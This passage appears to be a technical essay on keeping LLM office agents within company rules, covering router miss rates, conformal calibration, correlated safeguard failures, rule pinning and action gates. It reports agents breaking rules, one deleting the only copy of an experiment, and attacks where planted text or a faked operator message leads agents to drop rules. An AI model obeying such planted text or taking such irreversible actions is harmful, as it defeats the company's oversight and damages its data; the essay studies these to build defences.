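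A company that wants confidence in its own threshold can use a stricter method, Learn-Then-Test. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the method as treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test and returning one whose risk is below the target with a chosen probability. For 95% confidence in a 1% miss rate, the 500 cases would allow one miss instead of four. The threshold would fall from 0.0031 to 0.0004, so the router would load the rule more often. For a safety-critical rule, the reduction in misses usually justifies the extra false loads.

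Both methods, as described here, count misses, and lowering the threshold can never add a miss if there is room for every rule that qualifies. But if the software keeps only the top ten rules, loading more candidates can push out one that matters. Controlling violations directly has the same problem, because extra rules can distract the agent. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the ordinary guarantee can fail almost completely when lowering the threshold sometimes increases the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some losses of this kind, provided that adding or removing one calibration case hardly changes the chosen threshold. It is simpler to reserve enough space for all the rules that qualify and to test for violations separately.

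### Rare rules

If the designer calibrates one threshold for all rules together, the guarantee covers only the average miss rate. Like pooled recall, that average can look good even if the router always misses a rare rule.

The company can fix this by setting a separate threshold for each safety-critical rule. But with 40 such rules, it needs at least 3,960 cases in total for a 1% target on each, and 39,960 for 0.1%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to agents' tool calls, sets a separate threshold for each kind of field in a call and pools the high-risk kinds that have too few examples. Pooling requires fewer cases, but the guarantee then covers only the average of the pool, and the rarest rule can again do much worse than the rest.

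If every rule must share one threshold, another option, from Angelopoulos and colleagues, is to calculate each rule's threshold and use the most cautious. This protects all the rules but causes more false loads. It doesn't reduce the number of cases needed, because a single rule with only 50 cases would force the router to load everything.

### Traffic that has changed

The guarantee assumes that new requests come from the same mix as the calibration cases. Suppose the company moves to a new messaging tool, and 5% of the cases where the contract rule applies are now of a kind that was not in the calibration set. If the router misses all of these and 1% of the others, its miss rate is about 6%.

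If the designer knows how the mix of requests has changed, they can correct for it with weights. Angelopoulos and colleagues weight each calibration case by how many times as common that kind of request is now. The next request's weight replaces the extra 1 in the formula. Suppose 99 calibration cases with no misses have a total weight of 99. A request of average weight still gives 1/100, or 1%. A request from a group that is now five times as common gives 5/104, or 4.8%, so the router loads the rule. To get that request down to 1% and leave the rule out, the router needs calibration cases with no misses and a total weight of at least 495.

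This works only if the same request still calls for the same rules. If the legal department extends the contract rule to letters of intent, the old labels are wrong and no weighting will fix them. Weights also can't help with a kind of request that never appeared in the calibration set. Kotte recommends rechecking the guarantee when the traffic shifts, which requires fresh labels. A company could have people label a small random sample of real requests each week, including those where the router loaded nothing, because some of those needed a rule.

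### Steps that depend on one another

Steps from the same task aren't independent, and neither are repeated runs, so 500 calibration cases from 50 tasks may provide little more information than 50 independent cases, which is too few for a 1% target.

The designer can treat the whole task as one case and count it as a miss if the rule was absent at any step where it applied. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) similarly treats each family of related mathematics problems as one unit. A 1% target then means that the rule is missing at one or more relevant steps in at most 1% of the tasks where it applies, which is more useful than a limit of 1% of steps. This approach also needs 99 whole tasks instead of 99 steps.

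Changing the threshold can change the steps the agent takes. If the router loads the contract rule early, the agent may look up Dana's employer, and the later steps will then differ from those in the calibration set. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which the controlled setting affects which actions a system takes, and notes that the expected loss may then no longer rise or fall steadily as the setting changes. The designer should rerun complete tasks with the chosen threshold before relying on it.

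Routers with several stages raise a similar problem. Suppose a search narrows 2,000 rules to 100 and a model scores those. If each stage misses 1% of applicable rules, the two together can miss about 2%. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that earlier guarantees cover individual stages but don't establish that the complete procedure is safe. The designer can give each stage half the permitted risk, or calibrate on the rules that finally reach the agent. The second option also accounts for rules that the software selects but then drops during compaction.

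### Hazards nobody listed

Conformal risk control counts only the misses that someone has labelled. If the company forbids emailing contracts but has no rule about sharing links, no miss is counted when an employee asks for a link to the Hartley draft, because there is no rule for the router to leave out. Misses that the labellers overlook also go uncounted, however large the calibration set is.

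Reviewing incidents and near misses can uncover such hazards, and the company can then write new rules for them. A new rule starts with no calibration cases, and a router with a 1% target has to load it at every step until the company has collected at least 99.

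## How misses add up, and how to estimate the remaining risk

If a router misses the contract rule at 2% of the steps where it applies, the agent might break the rule in 14% of its tasks or in fewer than 1%. The rate depends on how many such steps a task contains, what the agent does when it doesn't see the rule, and whether misses are scattered or clustered.

### Four stages before the agent complies

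For the contract rule to stop the Hartley email, the router has to detect that a contract is about to leave the company and then find the rule. The software has to keep the rule in context, and the agent has to follow it. Suppose these four stages succeed 98%, 97%, 95% and 99% of the time. Multiplying the rates gives 89.4%, the share of such emails for which all four stages succeed.

The multiplication is exact if the tester measured each rate only on cases that passed the earlier stages. Multiplying rates from separate tests can give a wrong answer, because the same cases may cause errors at several stages. A vague request could keep the router from detecting the contract and also lead to a summary that omits the rule.

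This overlap reduces the total number of failures. If four stages have failure rates of 2%, 3%, 5% and 1%, the chain fails between 5% of the time, if every other failure falls on a case the weakest stage also gets wrong, and 11% of the time, if no two failures coincide. Independent failures give 10.6%, close to the maximum, so assuming independence is usually cautious for a chain. The same assumption is usually optimistic for backup safeguards, where harm requires all of them to fail.

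A failure at any of the first three stages leaves the agent without the rule, so the rest of the estimate uses one combined miss rate. In this example, that rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 9.7%.

### From one step to a whole task

Let m be the miss rate, a the chance that the agent breaks the rule when it is missing, and b the chance that the agent breaks it when it is present. The risk at one step where the rule applies is

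v = m·a + (1 − m)·b.

If m = 2%, a = 38% and b = 0, the risk per step is 0.02 × 0.38, or 0.76%. All three inputs are illustrative. The 38% is the share of runs in which Chen's agents broke a rule that a summary had dropped, and the other two are round numbers.

Suppose a task has 20 steps where the rule applies. If the router's misses are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − 0.0076)^20, or about 14%. But if the router chooses rules once and its error lasts for the whole task, only 2% of tasks are affected. Those tasks average 7.6 violations each, and nearly all of them have more than one.

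The next table adds an action gate that catches 90% of violations, independently of the router and of its own earlier results.

| How misses occur | Tasks with a violation, per 1,000 | Violations, per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Independently at each step | 142 | 152 |
| One error lasts the whole task | 20 | 152 |
| Independently, with the gate | 15 | 15 |
| One error lasts the whole task, with the gate | 11 | 15 |

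If misses are independent, the gate lowers the share of tasks with a violation from 14% to about 1.5%. It helps much less when one error lasts the whole task, because an agent that keeps trying to send contracts gives the gate many chances to miss one. If the first blocked email also ended the task, about 2 tasks in 1,000 would contain a violation.

The agent's behaviour can also persist from step to step. If an agent without the rule breaks it either at every step of a task or at none, only 0.76% of tasks contain a violation, but each of those contains 20. A risk of 0.76% per step can therefore mean that anywhere from 0.76% to 15.2% of tasks contain a violation, and the share reaches 15.2% only if no task contains more than one.

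The formula also gives the highest miss rate a company can accept. To keep 99% of these tasks free of violations when misses are independent, the risk per step must be at most 0.05%. With a = 38% and b = 0, the router can then miss the rule at most 0.13% of the time. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 2,300 independent trials with no misses.

### Whether errors compound in long runs

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to ordinary mistakes. It assumes a model that gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself. The model's chance of completing t steps is then p^t, so it can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. It has an even chance of completing 69 steps when p is 99%, and 693 steps when p is 99.9%. A small improvement per step therefore makes a large difference over a long task.

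Their experiments showed that real models don't have a constant error rate. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn but had the right total less than half the time within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

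To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, and it fell further as the researchers inserted more errors. Models that reasoned before answering weren't affected by their earlier mistakes. The tested models are now old, and adding numbers is very different from obeying rules. Still, an office agent that has already broken a rule by emailing a contract has that example in its context, which might make another violation more likely.

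Errors also cluster in realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and science. In programming, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

The programming figures imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, 63% of 20-step stretches would contain at least one error. With the clustering that Rahman and colleagues measured, the share falls to about 46%, counting from a correct step. Because errors cluster, fewer tasks go wrong than the average error rate suggests, but the affected tasks do worse.

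Rahman and colleagues interpret the jump as errors causing further errors. Some of it could also come from combining easy and hard tasks, because a wrong step is more likely to come from a hard task, where the next step is also more likely to be wrong. If one router miss leads to another, restoring the rule early prevents later violations, but if some requests are hard to route, the company has to fix the router for those requests.

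The same difficulty arises in a debate about how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work a task requires, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length. An agent with a 10-hour horizon would then complete tasks of about 9 minutes 99% of the time.

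In February 2026, Ord withdrew that hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A more flexible curve fitted METR's data better and implied that the chance of failure per minute falls during a task. With the typical shape Ord reports, the same agent would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about half a minute. METR's own curve fits slightly better still and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the flexible curve. Safety estimates depend on horizons at this level of reliability, which Ord concludes are deeply uncertain.

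*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't establish that the chance of failure falls within a task. If every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder, attempts at the hard ones mostly fail early. The remaining attempts are increasingly on easy tasks, so the average failure rate falls even though each task's rate stays the same. The same thing can happen with routing. If the router misses the contract rule 20% of the time in one tenth of tasks and never in the rest, its average miss rate is still 2%. With a = 38% and 20 steps, about 8% of tasks would contain a violation, compared with 14% if every task had the same miss rate.

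Zhao addresses this by running each task more than once. If failures come from a few hard tasks, two runs of the same task will usually agree, and if they come from chance, the runs will often differ. Using this method on METR's older data, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling failure rate for all five leading models, under assumptions that Zhao couldn't verify. In newer data, Zhao found such evidence for nine of ten leading models, but for none of them when using only tasks that METR had timed people doing. Even where there is such evidence, it shows that the failure rate rises within a task only if a long task behaves like a short one that continues.

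*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed, and finds that runs tend either to go well or to fail badly. A company can largely avoid relying on the assumption of independence by testing its router on whole tasks. If there are no violations in 300 varied tasks, each with a realistic number of steps where the rule applies, the share of such tasks with a violation is below about 1%, however the errors are distributed within each task.

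### Safeguards that fail together

The estimate of 1.5% with a gate assumes that the gate's mistakes are independent of the router's. In an example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), stacking several independent safeguards lowers the chance of failure from 1% to one in ten billion. But the router and the gate could fail together if both consult a company directory that wrongly lists Dana as an employee. The router would then leave out the contract rule, and the gate would let the email through.

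Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from a particle accelerator, describes it for two barriers. With a probability q_cc that one cause defeats both, and probabilities q₁ and q₂ that each fails otherwise, the chance that both fail is

q_cc + (1 − q_cc)·q₁·q₂.

If two independent barriers have failure rates q₁ and q₂ of 1% each, both fail together once in 10,000 times. A shared cause that makes both fail once in 1,000 times raises this to about 11 in 10,000. Halving q₁ would then hardly reduce the risk, but removing the shared cause would eliminate most of it.

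Engineers often summarise the problem with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values when components share a design, an environment or maintenance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for such similarities, including a shared manufacturer, when deciding which components to group. For a router and a gate, the similarities to look for would include the underlying model, the instructions, the directory and the text they read.

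Different authors can make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. It also reports a recent test with 12 language models, in which a majority vote over programs from five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

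Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

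That figure doesn't measure how often two models fail on the same case, which is what matters for a pair of safeguards. Other findings come closer to this. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a study in which nine models acting as judges, from seven model families, were equivalent to about two independent votes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families can overstate how diverse a system is.

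*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap for action gates, using 560 agent actions that a gate should block. One gate was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models that read the proposed action.

| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
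| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

When one language model missed a dangerous action, the other also missed it about half the time. The text patterns missed only about 12% of the actions the first model missed, close to their overall miss rate. Yang detected no link between the patterns' errors and the models' errors but couldn't establish that they were independent. No one was trying to fool the gates, and an attacker could look for actions that both the patterns and the models miss.

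Improving one gate doesn't always improve the pair. Yang added patterns for cloud services, which lowered the pattern gate's miss rate by a fifth. But when the gate ran behind three language models, the new patterns caught no additional dangerous actions, because the models had already caught all the ones those patterns matched.

A router and a gate do different jobs, so these results can only illustrate the possible effect. If the office agent's gate were a language model that missed half of the violations following a routing miss, the share of tasks with a violation would fall from 14% to 7%. If the gate were code that missed 12% of them, the share would fall to 1.8%. Testing the gate on ordinary violations wouldn't reveal this difference, so the company has to test it on the cases the router gets wrong.

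### Which input matters most

Published values for a, the violation rate without the rule, range from zero in Santos-Grueiro's trials to 100% in Ying and colleagues' rollback task. The zero result is consistent with a true rate of up to 14%. The table repeats the estimate with five values of a, keeping the other inputs the same. The last three columns show the share of tasks with at least one violation.

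| Broken without the rule (a) | Source of the value | Independent misses | One error lasts the whole task | Independent misses, with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | Salle and colleagues, rebuilding a program | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 14% | The most that Santos-Grueiro's trials allow | 5% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 38% | Chen | 14% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 62% | Ying and colleagues, ten kinds of work | 22% | 2% | 2.5% |
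| 100% | Ying and colleagues, rollback task | 33% | 2% | 3.9% |

If one error lasts the whole task, raising *a* above 14% makes almost no difference, because 20 opportunities are enough for the agent to break the rule at least once. If misses are independent, *a* matters a great deal. The lower two values of *a* are poor guides to the contract rule because employees will ask for the forbidden action. With *a* between 38% and 100%, independent misses give a 14% to 33% chance of at least one violation.

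The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at m = 2%, a = 38%, b = 0 and 20 steps, with independent misses and no gate. The miss rates come from earlier tests. RePolicy's model failed 0.6% of the time to pick the right policy from a library of 10, and MiniMax-M3 failed 17% of the time to open the right skill in Claude Code.

| Input | Range | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
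| Miss rate (m) | 0.6% to 17% | 4% to 74% |
| Broken without the rule (a) | 38% to 100% | 14% to 33% |
| Broken with the rule (b) | 0% to 1.6% | 14% to 38% |
| Steps where the rule applies | 5 to 50 | 4% to 32% |

The miss rate contributes most to the estimated risk, and it is also the input that the company can most easily measure and improve. But the rate at which agents break visible rules (b) could matter more. No agent broke the rule in Chen's 189 runs with the rule in full view, yet even if those runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as 1.6%. That would add twice as much risk per step as all the routing misses together.

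In the formula, when m is 2%, the agent has the rule at 98% of the steps, so adding one percentage point to b adds 0.98 points to the risk per step. Adding one point to m adds 0.38 points, and adding one to a adds only 0.02. A company that has already reduced the miss rate to 2% may reduce risk more by making the agent follow the rule reliably than by improving the router further. Finding no violations in a small test does not justify setting b to 0.

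### Weighting by exposure and severity

An average miss rate is useful only if the test contains the same mix of requests as real work. Reliability engineers call that mix the operational profile. Suppose the contract rule applies 400 times a month. In 300 of those cases, the employee mentions a contract, and the router misses the rule 0.5% of the time. In the other 100, the employee says something like "the Hartley draft", and the router misses the rule 10% of the time. On average, the router would miss the rule 11.5 times a month, a rate of 2.9%. If 90% of the test requests had mentioned a contract, the measured rate would have been 1.45%, about half the true rate.

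With a = 38% and b = 0, those 11.5 misses lead to about 4.4 leaked contracts a month. Their cost depends on what leaks and to whom. Suppose 98% of leaks cost $2,000 each and the other 2% cost $400,000. The average cost is then about $10,000, so the expected loss is about $44,000 a month. Severe leaks account for 80% of that loss, and the company should expect about one a year. It would learn more by identifying the contracts that could cause a severe leak than by estimating the cost of ordinary leaks more precisely.

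The pattern of misses also affects the total damage. If every leaked contract adds to the damage, independent and lasting errors are equally harmful in the earlier example, because both produce 152 violations per 1,000 tasks. If the first leak to a supplier does all the damage, the number of affected tasks matters more, and independent errors are about seven times as harmful as lasting ones.

Some harms don't belong in an average, because no number of months without incident makes up for them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method adapted from nuclear power and aerospace, in which assessors estimate a likelihood band and a severity band for each risk and record their evidence and assumptions. The office agent's report could then show the chance of a severe leak on its own line, so that it isn't obscured by the many minor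 ones.

Records of completed work are a poor source for these estimates because a company that counts only failed tasks would miss harm done during successful ones. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their agent runs, some of them in runs that tests scored as successes. None of the actions was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run, an agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long experiment.

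### Carrying the uncertainty through

Each input comes from a limited number of trials, so the estimate should be a range. Suppose the company tests its own agent and finds 6 misses in 300 independent cases, 19 violations in 50 runs without the rule, and no violations in 300 runs with it. The 95% intervals are about 0.7% to 4.3% for the miss rate (m), 25% to 53% for the violation rate without the rule (a), and zero to 1.2% for the violation rate with it (b). If a task has 20 steps and misses are independent, the estimated share of tasks with a violation ranges from 3%, using the lowest values, to 50%, using the highest.

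Combining all the extremes gives a cautious range, because the three errors are unlikely to all shift the result in the same direction. The company can get a narrower range with a simulation that draws plausible values of m, a and b thousands of times, calculates the result each time, and reports the middle 95% of results.

If one error lasts the whole task, the lower end of the range falls from 3% to 0.7%. More trials of the same kind won't settle whether misses are independent, but the company can narrow this part of the range by checking its logs to see whether a rule missing at one step is usually missing at the next.

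*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use such ranges to estimate the failure rate of a system of several models. The researchers had three models list the hazards on official chemical safety pages and took the majority vote as the answer. For each model, they estimated a range of failure rates for pages with one hazard and another for pages with several. They assumed that 20% of pages in use would have one hazard and 80% would have several, weighted the ranges accordingly, and then calculated the range for the majority vote.

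The vote failed on an estimated 3.6% to 6.2% of pages, while the best model alone failed on 0.05% to 3.6%. Voting protected the system against its weakest model but wasn't clearly better than using the best one. The researchers also accounted for failures in the vote-counting software. If that software fails on 5% of pages, the whole system fails at least that often, however many models vote. A router has the same limit if one program assembles the context, because adding a second rule selector can't prevent that program's errors.

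These ranges are too narrow because they treat 267 runs as independent, although the runs covered only nine chemicals. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each chemical once, the range for the vote widened to 4.8% to 41%. Even this range mainly reflects different starting assumptions and leaves out some of the uncertainty from the small sample.

### Why published rates don't transfer

In the formula, a must be the violation rate in the cases that the router misses. Multiplying m from one study by a from another can therefore give the wrong answer, even if both figures are accurate. Suppose that removing the contract rule from all test cases leads to violations in 38% of them. The router mostly misses vague requests, which also give the agent no reason to hesitate, so the violation rate in those cases might be 80%. The risk per step would then be 1.6%, twice the earlier figure.

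The units must also match. Chen's 38% is a rate per run, and applying it to each of 20 steps assumes every step is as tempting as the request that ended each run. Salle and colleagues' 0.6% is a rate per interval between compactions, which may include many steps. Published miss rates for skills usually measure whether an agent opened a file, but a safety estimate depends on whether the rule was in context when the agent acted.

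Miss rates can change greatly on unfamiliar cases. Yang's text patterns missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two collections that the developers had used to improve the patterns, but 52.9% in a collection about cloud services and other areas that the patterns didn't cover. A company whose work differs from the published test could see a similarly large change in either direction.

The miss rate also depends on what counts as a catch. One of Yang's language models often referred actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure applies only to a company that has someone to review the referrals.

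A company may not receive the same model that produced a published miss rate. When Yang repeated one set of judgements with a newer Claude Sonnet model and slightly different instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.8% to 17.0%. In another set, the provider's service ran 50 of 112 batches on a different version from the one Yang had requested, and in 36 of those the switch could be detected only from the version recorded with each call. A company should therefore log the version that handled each call, so that it knows when to retest.

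## Fallbacks when the router may be wrong

Even a good router will sometimes leave out the contract rule. The company's other safeguards then determine whether the Hartley draft reaches Dana. The company can keep the rule in context at every step, load it whenever the agent can send email, stop the agent when a rule is missing, check each email in code, or ask a person. Using every fallback for all 200 rules would make the agent slow and expensive, so the designer has to choose a suitable fallback for each rule.

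### Sorting the rules

The first considerations are how much harm breaking a rule would do and whether that harm could be undone. A letter in the wrong tone does little harm. A deleted file can be recovered if the company keeps deleted files for 30 days and somebody notices in time, but an emailed contract can't be recalled. Designers can sometimes make an action reversible, for example by holding outgoing mail for ten minutes, but the delay helps only if somebody checks the mail before it goes out. The router can handle rules whose breach is minor or easy to undo.

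For the remaining rules, the designer should ask whether code could recognise a breach from the proposed action and the company's records. Code can compare an address with the staff directory, but it can't reliably tell whether a letter to an unhappy customer admits liability. A rule that code can't check can stay in context permanently if it is one sentence long, but a ten-page procedure usually can't.

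Real traffic supplies few test cases for a rule that applies ten times a year, so the company will struggle to show that its router handles that rule reliably. If breaking such a rule would be serious, the rule shouldn't depend on the router. Human approval works best for rare actions, because every request takes someone's time.

| Kind of rule | Example | Fallback | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
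| Serious, and code can check it | No contracts to outsiders | Action gate and an always-on sentence | Keeping the gate's records accurate | A record is wrong, or nobody covered the case |
| Serious, short, and code can't check it | Never admit liability | Always-on sentence | A few tokens per step | The agent sees the rule and breaks it |
| Serious, long, and code can't check it | How to handle a harassment complaint | Always-on summary, with the full text tied to tools | More text in context | The summary omits an exception |
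| Serious, rare and a matter of judgement | Ending a supplier's contract | Human approval | Delay and staff time | The approver lacks a fact or stops reading closely |
| Moderate, and easy to correct | Quote prices in euros | Router, then a check before sending | Some rework | The check misses an error |
| Minor | Tone of letters | Router alone | An occasional poor letter | Nobody notices the pattern |

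### Keeping a rule in context

With constraint pinning, a rule that a router loads partway through a session is as protected from compaction as a rule in the system prompt. The software stores the exact text of each pinned rule outside the conversation, puts it back after every compaction, and checks that it is there.

In Chen's main test, pinning reduced violations after compaction from 30% to zero across 189 runs with seven models. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens. In a smaller test, agents also broke no rules when Chen pinned the relevant rule among 15 irrelevant ones.

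Pinning did not make the agents refuse more legitimate work. Chen gave three models seven tasks that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the spending limit. Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of these runs, compared with 90% for agents that had the same rules in an ordinary, uncompacted conversation. Seven tasks are too few to show that pinning makes agents more useful.

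Pinning also helps when someone writes a document to make the summary drop a rule. Chen planted several versions of such text in material that agents read. Without pinning, the most effective version for each model led to violations in 65% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 85% with GLM-5.1 and 100% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With pinning, which Chen tested only against two simpler attacks, no agent broke a rule. Better wording shouldn't change that result, because the software restores the rule whatever the summary leaves out.

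Pinning was less effective against a recent message that was faked to look like it came from the agent's operator and announced a policy replacing the pinned rules. Violations rose from zero to 17%. When Chen added a note that nothing in the conversation could override the pinned rules, the rate fell only to 10%. An office agent could receive such a message because it reads email from strangers. Changes to the rules should reach the software through a separate channel that no incoming message can imitate.

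Someone must also be able to state the rule, because software can't pin an unwritten understanding, such as that the legal department sees supplier correspondence first. For a long rule, the designer can pin one sentence and load the details separately. If 40 of the office agent's rules are safety-critical, pinning a 20-token sentence for each would take 800 tokens. Compliance can fall when many rules apply at once, so the designer shouldn't add minor rules to the pinned set.

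### Loading rules by tool, by group and again before acting

The software can load the full contract policy whenever the email tool is available, regardless of what the employee wrote. This fails if the agent can send the file another way, such as through a sharing link or a calendar invitation. The designer should list every tool that can move information out of the company and attach the policy to each one.

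Loading a whole group of rules protects against choosing the wrong rule within the group, but the router can still choose the wrong group, such as Correspondence instead of Contracts. Grouping rules by action avoids this, because all the rules about sending then load together, whichever department wrote them.

The software can also run the router again before an action with outside effects. For example, it can hold an email with an attachment and give the router the recipient, the file name and the attachment's first page. If the router finds an applicable rule that isn't in context, the software adds it and the agent decides again. This adds a model call for each such action, but not for every search or draft.

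*VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng et al., 2026) provides some evidence for choosing instructions at each stage. It describes an agent, used by the Mayo Clinic, that turns plans for medical studies into database queries. For each stage, the software selects instruction files and supplies the relevant parts. On complicated synthetic databases, this produced completely correct results in 95.1% of 144 runs, compared with 60.4% when the agent searched the same files with its own queries. The two methods also supplied different amounts of text in a different order, so the timing of the instructions may explain only part of the gap. The instructions covered how to find and link data, not what the agent must avoid.

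### Stopping when the rules don't fit

All these methods add text, so the complete rule set may no longer fit in the space reserved for it. Santos-Grueiro tested a preflight check in 48 constructed cases where space was limited. The check stops the agent before the model runs if the rules don't fit.

| What the software loaded | Continued with applicable rules missing | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable rules, no check | 25 of 48 | 0 |
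| Applicable rules, with some extra space | 20 of 48 | 0 |
| Applicable rules, with a preflight check | 0 | 25 of 48 |
| Every rule, with a preflight check | 0 | 48 of 48 |

Extra space fixed only 5 of the 25 silent failures, whereas the check turned all 25 into visible stops. Loading every rule stopped the agent each time, although the applicable rules alone would have fitted in 23 cases. Loading unnecessary rules can therefore make an agent that fails closed less useful. The test measured what reached the context but did not measure what an agent then did.

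When the rules don't fit in the context window, Santos-Grueiro suggests splitting the task, reserving more space, passing the case to a person, or blocking actions with outside effects. Blocking those actions is the mildest choice for an office agent, because the agent can still search and write drafts. The company can use the same restricted mode when the router times out, returns an unreadable answer, or can't find a rule's file. The office agent's 200 rules fit easily into a large context window, so such faults will probably stop it more often than a lack of space will.

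If the system fails closed, a router outage also stops email. If that happens often, employees will press the company to switch the check off, so the restricted mode has to let them send urgent messages themselves.

### When the agent can carry on without the instruction

VirtualTrialHarness has the opposite default. It uses keyword rules to propose instruction files, and a model helps when the match is uncertain. If this process selects no files, the agent can still write a query from the database's description or an existing draft.

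This is reasonable because the output is checked before anyone relies on it. Software tests the output for structure and consistency, analysts review the data sources and the links between them, and physicians confirm the clinical definitions. An error found during these checks delays the work but does not affect a patient's treatment.

But the drafts may well be wrong. In the same experiment, agents without any of the procedural files got none of the 144 complicated cases completely right. The errors can also be hard to notice, because a query that uses the wrong source may still run. When Li and colleagues adapted another research system for the test, its programs ran in 41 of 48 cases but produced completely correct results in only one.

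An agent can therefore proceed without an instruction if nothing irreversible happens before the review and the reviewers can recognise the error independently. Drafting a letter to Dana meets both conditions if someone who knows the rules reads the draft, but sending the letter does not. The office agent can therefore continue by default while drafting, but fail closed at the sending step.

### How an action gate works

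An action gate works even if the agent has never seen the rule. For the Hartley email, it would go through these steps:

1. The agent's model proposes a call to the email tool, with Dana's address and the draft attached. The software pauses the call.
2. The gate finds the rules attached to that tool. The tool's name determines the list, so a router isn't involved.
3. The gate collects the facts those rules require. The staff directory shows whether Dana is an employee, and the document register shows whether the file is a contract.
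4. The gate tests each rule and then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person.
5. If the gate blocks the call, it returns an error that names the rule. The agent can then try something else, such as suggesting that the employee contact the legal department.
6. The software logs the proposed call, the facts and the decision.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built a gate in *NOMOS* that takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. The gate ignores any claim by the agent that the user has approved a payment. For the contract rule, the company should be stricter and rely on the directory alone, since an employee may wrongly believe that Dana is a colleague.

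The form of a rule determines what happens when a fact is missing. Suppose an email is addressed to Dana, who has no entry in the directory. The rule "Block the email if a recipient is an outsider" lets it through, because nothing shows that Dana is an outsider. The rule "Allow the email only if every recipient is a confirmed employee" blocks it. Yu and colleagues call the second form a precondition and prefer it for rules about authorisation.

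Cautious rules can block much legitimate work. In a simulated workplace chat system, Yu and colleagues replaced a rule that never fired with a broader one that let the agent act only on targets the user had named. Successful attacks through planted text fell from 15 of 105 cases to none, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%. Office agents often have to find a recipient by reading a file or a thread, and this kind of rule would stop them from contacting that recipient.

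The check also has to apply to the action itself. Lim and colleagues tested ways to make a bank's agent verify a customer's identity before changing any records. One version used a program that tracked the stage of the conversation and sent the agent back if it reached the action stage too early. Another let the agent choose its steps, but code blocked every change until verification succeeded. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-v4-Pro with the required documents supplied.

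| Control | Tasks with an unauthorised change | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| Check tied to the conversation's stage | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Check on every tool that makes changes | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

The stage-based check failed because the program could misidentify the stage, much as a router can misclassify a request. The check on the tools let none of the 467 changes through before verification. It also more than doubled the cost, partly because some conversations became longer. Lim and colleagues tested this check on one model and ran each task once.

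Written instructions helped less. The same researchers permanently included skill files describing the correct procedure in the system prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 then made unauthorised changes in 15.6% of tasks, down from 41.7%, but its task completion rate also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%. Models that already reliably verified customers did not improve significantly. These rates also depend on which model plays the customer. Without skill files, Qwen3.5-Flash made unauthorised changes in 32.0% of tasks with one customer model and 10.4% with another.

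### What gates leave out

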